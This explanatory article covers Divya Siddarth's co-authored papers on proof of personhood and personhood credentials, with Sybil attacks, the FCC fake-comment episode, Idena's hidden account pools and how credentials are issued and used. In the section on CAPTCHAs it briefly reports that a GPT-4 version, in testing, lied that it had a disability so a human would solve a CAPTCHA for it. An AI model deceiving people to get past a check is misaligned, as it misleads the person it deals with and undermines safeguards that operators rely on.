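# Divya Siddarth's work on proof of personhood and personhood credentials

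## False identities online and Siddarth's part in the two papers

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an online account belongs to a unique human being. Websites, voting systems and public consultations need such a method to give each person a single vote, share or account, because on most of the internet one person can open many accounts. Divya Siddarth, a researcher on participatory technology and democratic governance, has co-written two papers on the problem. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews blockchain projects in which people vouch for or test one another. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), which has 32 authors including Siddarth, proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and discloses nothing else.

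### The Sybil attack

In 2017 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

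Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six marketing firms to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but the firms fabricated comments under the names of real consumers. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A 19-year-old student used automated software to send 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under fake names. The investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments in favour.

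Adler and colleagues describe all of the nearly 18 million comments as "bot-generated", which is too broad. The term fits the comments the student's software produced, but the largest block came from firms that copied names and addresses they already held, and one firm took its names from a data breach. Those comments would have passed a check that each name belonged to a real person, but the FCC had no evidence that the people named had sent them.

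Without the fake comments, a little over four million remain, so one student submitted nearly twice as many comments as all the genuine commenters together. About 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules and about 8.5 million opposed them, so the FCC could learn almost nothing about public opinion from a simple count. The industry campaign nonetheless wanted volume. Arbel reported that the campaign wrote in internal documents of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

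In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one actor creates many false identities to gain influence or rewards meant for many people. A sockpuppet is an account presented as a person who does not exist. Sybil resistance is a system's ability to stop one person from holding many identities.

Without proof of personhood, "one person, one vote" becomes "one account, one vote". If 1,000 people vote honestly, one opponent can outvote them by opening 1,001 accounts, and has to pay only for the accounts, which are cheap. Siddarth and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of an average of two billion fake accounts a quarter.

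Some voting rules make the problem worse. Under quadratic voting, a rule meant to favour broad support over intense support, casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits. A person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes from one account, or 100 votes by splitting the credits equally among 100 accounts.

Peer-to-peer networks guard against faulty or hostile computers by spreading each task over several machines, but this safeguard fails if one machine can pose as many. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, showed that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

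Cryptocurrencies partly avoid this problem by counting something other than people. Under proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses, influence depends on computing power. Under proof of stake, it depends on how much of the currency a participant owns. Creating a thousand false accounts gains nothing in either system, because they add no computing power or coins. But people with more resources get more influence. Siddarth and colleagues call the results "one-CPU-one-vote" and "one-dollar-one-vote", and argue that they have turned most blockchain governance into rule by the wealthy.

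### Anonymous credentials and pseudonym parties

The 2024 proposal draws on two older lines of work, one of them from cryptography. An anonymous credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove one specific statement, such as that they are over 18, without revealing anything else. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to the 1980s and to David Chaum, who promised "transaction systems to make Big Brother obsolete" in a 1985 article on it. The holder can show a website that they have a valid credential, but not which one, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals only that a statement is true.

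This protects privacy, but the cryptography cannot verify that the statement was true to begin with. If the statement is "this is a person who has no other credential", its reliability depends entirely on the issuer, the body that checks people and grants the credentials.

The other line of work began with that check. In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Ford and a co-author, J. Strauss, proposed the pseudonym party, an event at which people get an anonymous token by being present at a set place and time. Ford (2021), in *Proof of Personhood*, a talk on the history of the field, set out the procedure:

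- Attendees enter a closed or cordoned-off lobby before a deadline.
- At the deadline the organisers shut the entrance and let nobody back in.
- Attendees leave the lobby one at a time, and each gets one scanned code at the exit.

Nobody has to give a name or show a document, because the method relies only on the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. Groups in different cities can hold parties with the same deadline, and a person can still collect only one token. But Ford lists the time and mobility needed to attend among the barriers to taking part, and asks whether rich participants could buy the votes or rewards of poorer ones.

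Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues later coined the name "proof of personhood" in *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), by contrast with proof of work and proof of stake, and designed a cryptocurrency, PoPCoin, based on the idea. They wanted to hold online identities accountable by tying each to a physical person, while keeping that person anonymous.

Both of Siddarth's papers depend on the distinction between identity and personhood that Ford drew in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020). Identity distinguishes people by their attributes or affiliations. Personhood, in Ford's sense, gives every real person a right to participate regardless of identity, and people should keep that right even if their documents are lost or stolen.

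Adler and colleagues class a personhood credential as a kind of anonymous credential and liken it to a proof-of-personhood system. They chose a new term because proof-of-personhood systems often serve a particular purpose, such as distributing a cryptocurrency, and often aim for a single identity per person worldwide.

### Why ordinary checks fall short

Most websites already have some defence against false accounts. In August 2024, Adler and colleagues sorted these defences into five groups and looked for four faults: a defence might fail against capable AI, shut out some people, collect too much information about users, or rely on something that one person can easily get many times.

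Behavioural filters test for things that people do and software does not. The best known is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as reading distorted letters, which dates from the early 2000s. Long before bots could solve CAPTCHAs, they could get past them by sending the puzzle to a human worker paid a fraction of a cent. In testing, a version of GPT-4 that could not process images pretended to have a disability to persuade a suspicious human to solve one for it. By 2024, models that could process images could solve some types directly.

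Many websites use CAPTCHAs to make abuse too expensive, without expecting them to stop every bot, but cheaper AI undermines that aim too. Making the puzzles harder is a poor solution because people also have to solve them. Filters based on mouse movement or scrolling have a similar problem. As software behaves more like people, a filter strict enough to catch it will also block real visitors.

Four years earlier, Berman and Siddarth (2020) had criticised CAPTCHAs in an essay for the news site CoinDesk. They argued that because algorithms generate these puzzles, algorithms can always solve them eventually. The inference is loose, because cryptography depends on problems that computers can easily create but cannot feasibly solve. But a CAPTCHA also has to be easy for almost any human, which leaves much less room to make it hard for computers. Berman and Siddarth also argued that people's answers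 help train the pattern recognition that defeats the test.

Requiring payment makes each extra account cost money. A subscription that deters a spammer with thousands of accounts also deters people on low incomes, and it does little against fraud that earns more than the fee. Some services require a valid credit card without charging it, but users can get around this with virtual card numbers.

Methods for detecting AI content include watermarks, records of a file's origin, databases of known AI output, and software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. An adversary can alter the output or strip the record, and users of some open-source models can delete the watermarking step from the code. Adler and colleagues have a stronger objection, which would hold even if detection were perfect. An operator could run thousands of sockpuppets that only repost what real people wrote. The posts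 would contain no AI content, but the apparent support for them would still be false.

Document and appearance checks require a live video call or a selfie with a driving licence. These come closest to establishing that one particular person is behind an account, but they do it by identifying that person, which is more than a forum or a poll needs. They also leave the service with sensitive records to protect. They are also not secure. Adler and colleagues point to AI tools that make a realistic selfie of any person with a matching licence, a trade in photographs of people holding up their passports, and a $25 million fraud in Hong Kong that succeeded despite a video call.

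Phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys are the weakest evidence that each account belongs to a different person. A code sent by text message gives some sign that the user has a phone, though virtual number services have weakened even that. The larger problem is that one person can hold many numbers, addresses and keys. Phone numbers and email addresses can also help companies follow a person from site to site, so a user may lose privacy without giving the website much assurance.

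### Siddarth's role

Siddarth is the first author of the 2020 review *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, followed by Sergey Ivliev, Santiago Siri and Paula Berman, a co-founder of the nonprofit Democracy Earth. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Siddarth and Berman co-wrote the entire text. Ivliev worked mainly on the section defining proof of personhood and on the analysis of each project's decentralisation, privacy and scalability, and Siri mainly on the introduction and conclusion.

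The review gives Siddarth's affiliation as the RadicalXChange Foundation in New York. Its conflict-of-interest statement mentions only one thing about her, that Microsoft Research India had employed her since August 2018. The statement also discloses that Berman and Siri had helped to develop one of the projects under review and had contributed informally to another, and that Ivliev was an active member of a third project's community.

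The CoinDesk essay of 27 October 2020 makes the political case more bluntly. It gives Siddarth's affiliations as Microsoft's Office of the CTO and RadicalXChange. Berman and Siddarth argue that states and large platforms have gained power by controlling how people prove who they are. They want services to ask "is this the only account you control?" instead of "who are you". They dismiss regulation as an "inherently defeatist path", though they concede that the existing proof-of-personhood networks were still too fragile or too complex for wide use. Much of this repeats the review's conclusion, including its quotations from Edward Snowden and Max Weber. Like the two papers, the essay is joint work, so it is not evidence of Siddarth's views apart from her co-author's.

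Her role in the 2024 paper is less clear. Adler and colleagues list Siddarth as one of 15 "primary authors" out of 32, meaning those who contributed most to the paper's direction and content. Three of the 15 are corresponding authors and come first. The other 12 are listed alphabetically, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed. Her listed affiliation is the Collective Intelligence Project.

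The 2020 essay treated state control of identity as part of the problem, whereas the 2024 paper suggests that a state could issue a credential to everyone with a tax number. This difference does not show that Siddarth changed her mind, because the 2024 paper, according to its acknowledgments, does not give the full point of view of any co-author. The co-authors also disagree about the best root of trust, which is whatever an issuer relies on to know that an applicant is a new, real person. Some prefer government documents, while others prefer biometrics or a web of trust, in which existing members vouch for new ones.

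### Public input to AI

False identities are relevant to Siddarth's work on public participation in decisions about AI. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project published a plan for Alignment Assemblies, which gather public views on how AI systems should behave. Adler and colleagues cite the assemblies when discussing consultations that sockpuppets could swamp, and describe public input on AI as an emerging case in which organisers need representative opinions. They add that requiring each participant to prove personhood would also make it harder for the losing side to dismiss the result as the work of bots, though they call such uses speculative.

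An open online consultation about AI has the same weakness as the FCC's. Choosing participants at random does not fix this if organisers draw them from a list of accounts, because if half the accounts are sockpuppets, about half the sample will be too. Proof of personhood would remove the sockpuppets from the list, but it would do less against real people who act together. Adler and colleagues recall an online poll to name a new flavour of Mountain Dew, which pranksters flooded until "Hitler did nothing wrong" was among the leading entries. A limit of one vote per person would have reduced the pranksters' influence to match their actual number, but they could still have won if enough of them had voted.

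## How people can verify each other without a central authority: the 2020 review

By 2020 many designers of digital identity systems wanted people to hold their own credentials. But a credential still counted only because a government, bank or company had signed it, so trusting the credential meant trusting the signer. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth and her co-authors ask, "Who verifies the verifier?" They want an alternative to both states and large internet platforms, citing an estimate that official ID is a problem for 1.1 billion people and objecting to the platforms' record on surveillance and data misuse.

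The 2020 review covers seven blockchain projects whose members verify one another by voting on applicants, vouching for people they know, or interpreting pictures. Siddarth and her co-authors call these inputs "subjective" and argue that human judgement is a strength to build on, though most identity systems try to eliminate it. Such judgement is hard for computers to imitate, and no single authority controls it.

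### What a system has to achieve

Siddarth and colleagues take two conditions for Sybil resistance from earlier work by Wang and De Filippi. Identities must be unique, so that no two people share an identifier, and singular, so that no person can get more than one. A Sybil attack breaks singularity. Neither condition covers who controls an account after a real person passes the check, and this gap later caused serious trouble for one of the projects.

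The 2020 review also calls for self-sovereignty and privacy. Self-sovereignty means that anybody can create and control an identity without a central third party. Privacy means that people can get and use an identity without revealing who they are. Together with Sybil resistance, these goals form the "Decentralized Identity Trilemma", so called because they are hard to achieve together. A passport check catches duplicates well, but it depends on a state and reveals the holder's name. A forum that lets anyone register under any name protects privacy but doesn't prevent duplicate accounts.

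The proposed solution combines a task with a reward. The task should be easy for a person to do once, hard for the same person to do twice, and hard for AI. The reward should be large enough that honest members gain more by staying than by selling their place. All the projects except Upala paid members a basic income in cryptocurrency or planned to. The balance is difficult to strike because the reward also attracts cheats.

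The review covers six methods, and most of the projects combine several of them. Three are pseudonym parties, webs of trust and reverse Turing tests, such as CAPTCHAs. The other three are intersectional identity, token-curated registries and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Intersectional identity systems check a person against many overlapping groups, such as colleagues, classmates and neighbours, so that no single group decides who counts as a person. Token-curated registries give members tokens that gain value if the members keep a list accurate. DAOs use programs on a blockchain to hold shared funds and carry out their members' votes.

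### Idena's picture puzzles

Idena, which launched in August 2019, combines a reverse Turing test with an online pseudonym party. A newcomer needs an invitation from a member. At a fixed time, about every two weeks in 2020, everyone on the network logs in and solves a set of puzzles called FLIPs. Each one shows the same pictures in two different orders, and the player picks the order that tells a story. In one example, someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients and fries the dough to make pancakes. Members then make new puzzles for later rounds.

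Idena limits the time for its test to stop people from taking it twice. In *Compressed to 0*, a 2024 study of Idena, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman report that members had two minutes to solve six puzzles. They estimate from anecdotal evidence that an exceptionally quick person could maintain two accounts or, very rarely, three. Members must keep taking the test to keep their identities.

By October 2020 Idena had validated 4,012 identities and was paying each the equivalent of $50–60 a month. Siddarth and colleagues accepted Idena's argument that people should make the puzzles, in line with the CoinDesk essay's objection to computer-generated CAPTCHAs. They also expected pictures to work better than text, because language models were getting better at written common-sense questions and pictures do not require a shared language.

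*Who Watches the Watchmen?* gives scores of 95% for people and 60–76% for AI on a test where guessing gets 50%. The evidence for the AI range is thin. The preprint cites one 2020 piece, by Jan Moritz, and that piece's title mentions only the 60% figure.

*FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) reports a much larger test, using 11,674 puzzles from Idena's early rounds. People had answered these correctly 95.3% of the time. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models scored 85.2%. Idena requires 75% for "Verified" status, which can carry a vote, and 92% for its highest status, "Human". On average, both therefore did well enough for the lower status but not the higher one.

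The experiment also weakens the case for using pictures. GPT-4 Turbo chose between the two sequences using only another model's written descriptions of each picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher from descriptions (75.2%) than from the pictures themselves (69.6%). An attacker could turn a visual puzzle into a written one, the kind Siddarth and colleagues had considered more vulnerable.

Plesner and colleagues concluded that Idena's use of the puzzles for security "might be flawed". The scores from their test are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026, because newer models are far more capable and would probably do better on the same puzzles. But the test used puzzles from before August 2022, when Idena added visual noise to its pictures to make them harder for software.

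### Vouching and social graphs

Duniter, a project that began in 2013 under the name uCoin, is a web of trust whose members receive a daily payment in a currency called Ğ1. A newcomer needs vouches from five existing members. Members agree to vouch only for people they have met in person or know well enough to reach through several channels, such as email, phone and video calls.

The newcomer must also be at most five steps from Duniter's "referent members", who are central in the network. If Alice is a referent member and has vouched for Bruno, who has vouched for Chloé, then Chloé is two steps from Alice. False members could vouch for more false members, and the rule limits how far such a chain can extend from people whom others trust.

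Collecting five vouches takes time, which gives members a chance to notice an attack, but it also slows growth. In September 2020 Ğ1 had 2,801 holders, mostly in France and nearby countries.

BrightID uses an algorithm called GroupSybilRank to look for false identities in the social graph, a map of which members are connected. An attacker can create a thousand accounts and connect them to one another, but getting real people to connect to them is much harder. The false accounts should therefore form a cluster with few links to the rest of the network. GroupSybilRank starts from a few trusted "seed" members and scores everyone else by how closely their groups are connected.

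Applications can run their own copy of the analysis and choose their own seeds, so they do not all have to accept the same verdict about a person. But the network's founding team selected the computers that kept the registries, and only 556 users had a positive score in September 2020. The map of connections was also public, so identifying one member could help identify others. A charity planned to pay each user $1 a month, partly to encourage attacks that would reveal weaknesses.

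### Votes, deposits and pooled money

Humanity DAO, which launched in May 2019, asked members to vote on each applicant. Applicants submitted a social media profile and a fee, which they lost if the members rejected them. The project gained about 640 members, including well-known people in the Ethereum community, but growth stalled once the early enthusiasts had joined. The project also promised each member a dollar a month from a basic income fund of about $2,500, which would have lasted less than four months if all 640 had claimed it.

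Humanity DAO's founder told Siddarth and colleagues that attackers hit the project repeatedly. One attack changed its program so that joining became prohibitively expensive. The creators could do little to repair it because they had given up most of their power to alter the program after launch, for the sake of decentralisation. The project closed in January 2020.

Kleros, a system for settling disputes online, had proposed a registry called Proof of Humanity. Applicants submit a video of themselves, and existing members back them with a deposit. Anyone who correctly identifies a false or duplicate entry can claim the deposit, and an online court settles disagreements. Members who vouch for a fake lose their place in the registry. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a video of someone's face is biometric data. The registry was operating by December 2023, and Ohlhaver and colleagues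 cite a court case in which someone submitted evidence of sockpuppets.

Upala uses money to measure trust. Members belong to groups that share a pot of money, and a member's score is the amount they may take from it. Taking the money deletes their identity, so a high score means that the group trusts them not to take it. Rich groups can afford higher scores, and a panic could lead everyone to take the money at once.

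The Equality Protocol scores people according to the DAOs they belong to. A DAO's rating depends on how equally it distributes shares among its members and on votes about how well it keeps out duplicate members. But the voters' scores depend on the result, so they have a reason to favour their own organisations.

### The authors' verdict and their ties to the projects

Siddarth and colleagues are enthusiastic about the aims of these projects but much more cautious about their security. Four of the seven rely mainly on a web of trust, and they found no evidence that such networks can withstand several kinds of attack at once. An attacker could join many small groups under different names and build real relationships in each. If the groups do not overlap, nobody is likely to notice. The false identities would also be difficult to detect with an algorithm such as BrightID's, because real people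 would be connected to them.

Siddarth and her co-authors observe that such projects grow at a "human rate", more slowly than other ways of authenticating users. They add that democratic decisions can tolerate a small share of false identities, so a system can be useful without being perfect.

Siddarth and her co-authors rated Idena as the only project that was both fully decentralised and privacy-preserving, and they described its defence against Sybil attacks as effective at the time. But they were unsure whether its puzzles would still work as AI improved, and they warned that people might sell their identities or take the tests for hire.

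Siddarth's three co-authors had ties to projects under review. Ivliev had ties to Idena, while Berman and Siri had ties to the Equality Protocol and unpaid ties to Kleros' Proof of Humanity. Ivliev's work included the analysis of decentralisation and privacy, where Idena did especially well. The authors did criticise all three projects, and their criticisms included the Equality Protocol's conflict of interest and Kleros' use of biometric data.

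### Hidden control of accounts on Idena

The review's warning about people taking tests for hire proved correct three weeks after it came out. On 2 December 2020, a Russian operator wrote to Idena's team about running a "human pool". The operator had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests, or recruit others to take them, for pay in local currency.

Ohlhaver and colleagues investigated how far this practice had spread between Idena's launch and May 2022. Their analysis focuses on who holds an account's private key, the secret code that controls the account and its money. Some operators had altered Idena's software so that the people taking the tests never saw the key.

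Operators were hard to count at first because each account appeared to be independent. In March 2021 Idena began to let accounts join openly into pools, partly to bring hidden groups into view. This gave the researchers a list to work from. They checked by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, and looked for two signs that an outsider held the keys:

- Many accounts joined a pool or shut down at the same moment or one directly after another.
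- Rewards flowed to the pool's operator and then often to a currency exchange, without returning to the members.

All 31 pools showed signs of outside control, with minor exceptions in how the money moved. The researchers then traced payments between pools and counted linked pools as one entity, which left 23 entities. By May 2022 these made up less than 0.6% of all the separate entities on the network, but they controlled at least about 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

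The 40% figure is probably too low, because the researchers did not check 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman, who also co-wrote the 2020 review, held its tokens. They stood to gain from a result more favourable to Idena, which makes this one more credible.

The evidence is weaker on what the people taking the tests understood. Ohlhaver and colleagues call most of them "puppets", who did not know about their keys or did not understand what the keys were for. They infer this partly from the lack of public complaints and of any advertising for key-holding services. Some members may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. But operators with about 14% of the network's accounts admitted paying people to take the tests. An operator who holds a member's key controls the account, whether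 or not the member handed it over knowingly.

Paying people for control of their verified accounts can be profitable. Suppose a network pays $55 a month for each verified identity, about what Idena paid in 2020. An organiser who recruits 100 people, pays each of them $20 a month and controls their accounts would collect $5,500, pay out $2,000 and keep $3,500 a month.

In this example, a hundred real people take the test, and each has one identity, so the identities are unique and singular. But one organiser controls all 100 accounts, which is what a Sybil attacker wants. A harder puzzle would not help, because real people would still solve it. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore distinguish between keeping out bots, which Idena did in this period, and keeping out people whom someone else directs like bots.

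Higher rewards alone would not solve the problem either. If the network paid $110 and the organiser still paid $20, the monthly profit would rise to $9,000. The business would fail if the recruits knew what their accounts earned and could easily collect the money themselves, because few would accept $20. On Idena, collecting the full reward meant running a program continuously, keeping a reliable internet connection and exchanging cryptocurrency for local money. Lower rewards did not stop the operators. A test round could bring in as little as $2 for about half an hour's work, but the researchers put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where two of the largest operators were based.

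Idena tried to prevent the sale of accounts. It locked away 20% of each member's rewards, and withdrawing that money ended the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore sell the account, take the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. A buyer would also have to pass a new test every one to three weeks. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that these rules discouraged sales, but that operators responded by hiring people, who could return for every test.

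Open pools made the operators visible but also cut their costs, because a pool needed to run only one program for all its accounts. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, while independent accounts fell from 62% to 27%.

The pool operators gained money but little political power, because Idena gave each pool a single vote. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts had about 2.4% of the votes, while independent accounts had about 89%. The independent members used their majority to change the system to combine proof of personhood with proof of stake, so that members' locked funds also counted. Idena was still running in January 2025, when it had reached its 153rd round.

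## How a personhood credential is issued and used

Idena could verify that a person had taken its test, but not who controlled the account afterwards, and no organisation was responsible for finding out. The 2024 paper reintroduces such an organisation, the issuer, which could be a government, a nonprofit or a company. After one check by the issuer, the holder can use the credential with many service providers.

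Everybody has to trust the issuer, which seems to bring back the problem that the 2020 review set out to avoid. Adler and colleagues respond by limiting what an issuer can learn about its users and proposing that people choose among several issuers.

### The two requirements

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as a digital certificate showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. Their two requirements are a credential limit and unlinkable pseudonymity.

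The credential limit is the rule that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. It has two parts:

- Issuers check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one of their credentials.
- Credentials expire, or holders periodically show that they are still the people who enrolled. This restricts the use of credentials that someone has sold or stolen.

Unlinkable pseudonymity gives the holder a separate pseudonym for each service, and nobody else can connect them. It has three parts:

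- The issuer stores as little identifying information as possible.
- The service learns only that the user holds a valid credential or, with the user's permission, that the user has not yet used it there.
- The issuer does not learn when or where people use their credentials, and services cannot match their users, even if issuers and services pool their records.

The limit on credentials applies to each issuer separately, so a person can hold credentials from several issuers. Unlinkability covers only the credential itself, so two websites can still recognise the same visitor from browser settings or an email address.

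### Enrolment

Adler and colleagues describe three roots of trust, which issuers can also combine: identity documents, biometrics and webs of trust.

Identity documents are useful because governments already limit how many each person can get. A passport is better evidence than a library card because it is harder to obtain in large numbers. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, and international standards let organisations outside the government check the signature. A nonprofit could therefore issue credentials based on passports without running its own identity checks.

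Around 850 million people have no official identity document. Some documents, including many US identity cards, have no chip, so online checks often rely on a photo or video that an applicant can fake. A person with two nationalities may also have two passports, and an issuer that gives one credential per passport would give that person two.

Biometric systems measure a lasting physical feature, such as an iris, palm or fingerprint, and compare it with those of everyone already enrolled. Their main strength is that nearly everybody has a feature to measure. But the comparison has to be extremely accurate. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons, an issuer with 10 million members would wrongly turn away about one new applicant in 100, because it compares each applicant with every member. Error rates can also differ between demographic groups.

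The measuring device is another weakness. Outsiders cannot easily verify that special hardware has no backdoor, while an ordinary camera may be easier to fool with a fake. Publishing the hardware's design helps but does not prove that a particular device follows it. The issuer also has to process sensitive data about people's bodies, which many civil liberties groups oppose.

A web of trust doesn't need documents or scans. The issuer only has to check the first few members in some other way, perhaps at a pseudonym party. Adler and colleagues consider vouching strong evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that the person has only one credential, because separate circles of friends could each vouch for the same person. They refer readers to *Who Watches the Watchmen?* for a review of these methods. That paper had described the same weakness four years earlier.

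They suggest adding a biometric check to catch duplicates, such as a private photo that the system can compare with others without showing it to strangers. They concede that this may defeat the purpose of choosing a web of trust. They also suggest looking at users' locations, transactions and devices, which would be hard to reconcile with storing as little information as possible.

### Using the credential

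Adler and colleagues do not prescribe one protocol, but they sketch how existing cryptographic tools could meet the requirements. The process has four steps:

1. At enrolment, the user's device creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys, and the secret key stays with the user.
2. When a service asks for proof of personhood, the device computes a tag from the secret key and the service's name. Cryptographers call this tag a nullifier.
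3. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the user has a secret key matching some public key on the list, and that the tag comes from the same secret key.
4. The service checks the proof and looks for the tag in its own records. If the tag is new, the user can open an account.

The proof has to cover the tag as well as the key, because otherwise a user could invent a new tag for every account.

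One simple way to compute a tag is to turn the service's name into a number, raise that number to the power of the user's secret key, divide by a fixed prime number and keep the remainder. Suppose the prime is 23 and Amina's secret key is 9. A forum's name becomes 7 and a shop's name becomes 10:

- At the forum, Amina's tag is 7⁹ mod 23 = 15.
- At the shop, Amina's tag is 10⁹ mod 23 = 20.

If Amina tries to open a second account at the forum, her device has to send the tag 15 again, and the forum refuses. Ben, whose secret key is 14, gets the tag 2 there and can open an account. If the forum and the shop compare records, they see 15 and 20, but nothing in the records shows that both belong to Amina.

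With numbers this small, anyone could find Amina's secret key by trying all 22 possibilities. Real systems use numbers too large for this to be feasible. Finding the secret key from the tag means solving a discrete logarithm problem, and much of today's cryptography depends on that problem being hard.

A service can also allow more than one account per person. If the forum wants to allow three, it can accept tags for the names "forum-1", "forum-2" and "forum-3". Amina could then open at most three accounts, and the forum could not connect them to one another.

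The proof hides Amina only among the people on the list. If an issuer has enrolled five people, the forum knows that she is one of the five. Timing can also reveal who she is, for example if she opens an account moments after the issuer adds her key.

### Why there should be several issuers

If people could get unlimited credentials, issuers would have little power over them. Issuers would also need less data, because they would not have to check whether an applicant had enrolled before. But services could not limit how many accounts each person had, so the credentials would do little against Sybil attacks.

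A single issuer that gave each person one credential would be much more effective. But people who objected to its method would have to accept it or give up every service that required the credential, and anyone the issuer wrongly refused would have nowhere else to apply.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person only one credential. The limit on how many accounts one person can open at a service is then the number of issuers the service accepts times the number of accounts it allows per credential. If it accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, the limit is three. Under a similar rule for comments, the student who sent the FCC 7.7 million comments could have sent at most three without obtaining other people's credentials.

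A limit of three credentials per person would stop most spam, but people could still use extra credentials to distort a vote. If 1,000 people vote with one credential each, 334 opponents with three credentials each can beat them 1,002 to 1,000. A service could accept only one issuer for votes, but that would bring back the problems of a single issuer.

Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the overlap. A service could accept issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Or issuers that rely on the same identity card could privately check whether an applicant has already used that card with another issuer. They say these problems will not be easy to solve and call for more research.

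They also argue that a credential limit makes credentials expensive to buy, because people would be reluctant to sell their only one. This argument is weaker when there are several issuers, because someone who needs one credential and can get three could sell the other two.

### Lost and stolen credentials

The less an issuer knows about its users, the harder it is to replace a lost credential. An issuer might record which passport numbers people have used to enrol, but not which public key belongs to which passport. It could then prevent a second enrolment, and anyone who stole its records could not tell which key belonged to which user. But the issuer could not tell either, so it would not know which key to cancel when a user lost one.

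But if Amina loses her phone, the issuer cannot tell which key to cancel. If it refuses to give her a new credential, she is locked out. If it gives her one without cancelling the old one, anybody could get two credentials by pretending to have lost the first.

The issuer could solve this by recording that a particular key belongs to Amina. It still could not see where she uses the credential, because the zero-knowledge proof does not reveal her key. But the record would be sensitive, and Adler and colleagues say issuers should encrypt it. They also suggest backup codes, hardware tokens and security questions whose answers do not identify the user.

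Short expiry dates reduce the need for records, but they make everyone renew more often. If credentials last 30 days, a thief can use a stolen one for at most 30 days, and its owner waits no longer than that for a replacement. Having several issuers also helps, because the owner can apply to another one.

When renewing a credential, an issuer also has to choose between making bans last and making stolen keys useless. If Amina's new credential has a new secret key, it produces new tags, and if the forum banned her last month, it will no longer recognise her. If she keeps the old secret key, the ban still works, but so does any copy of the key that a thief has made.

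### Can AI pass the enrolment check?

Adler and colleagues based their proposal on two limits of AI. It could not convincingly pass for a person offline, which is meant to keep it from getting credentials, and it could not break strong cryptography, which is meant to keep it from forging them.

The offline limit does not require every applicant to meet the issuer. A passport can be enough, because getting one requires some steps in person. But a passport shows only that a real person once obtained it, not that the same person is now applying. If the issuer compares the applicant's face with the passport photo over a video call, an attacker with a stolen passport only has to pass as its holder on the call, which AI could already help with in 2024. The offline limit gives full protection only when applicants appear in person, before staff or a device that the issuer can trust.

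Even a perfect in-person check would not stop an operator from paying people to enrol and hand over their credentials, as operators did on Idena. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" of this kind if services let people use a credential without limits. With a limit of one account per credential, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts on a forum must recruit 1,000 people. But the operator could use those credentials on 50 services and get 50,000 accounts, which makes recruiting people much more worthwhile.

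### Can AI break the cryptography?

In 2026 AI began to find new attacks on cryptography, but none of the published attacks broke a system in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.

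On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The most prominent result was a faster quantum attack on some structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members had received the results two weeks earlier, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on encryption keys, or ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

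The attack needs so many operations because its advantage appears only at enormous sizes. Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it becomes more efficient than older attacks when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

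These results have little bearing on the credentials that Adler and colleagues describe. Many existing designs for anonymous credentials and zero-knowledge proofs use elliptic curves, an older kind of cryptography based on a form of the discrete logarithm problem. Lattices matter mainly as a possible replacement, so the reassurance from NIST and CIRG applies to cryptography that credential systems might adopt later, not to the elliptic curves many would use today. Another type of zero-knowledge proof, the zk-STARK, relies on hash functions and needs neither lattices nor elliptic curves.

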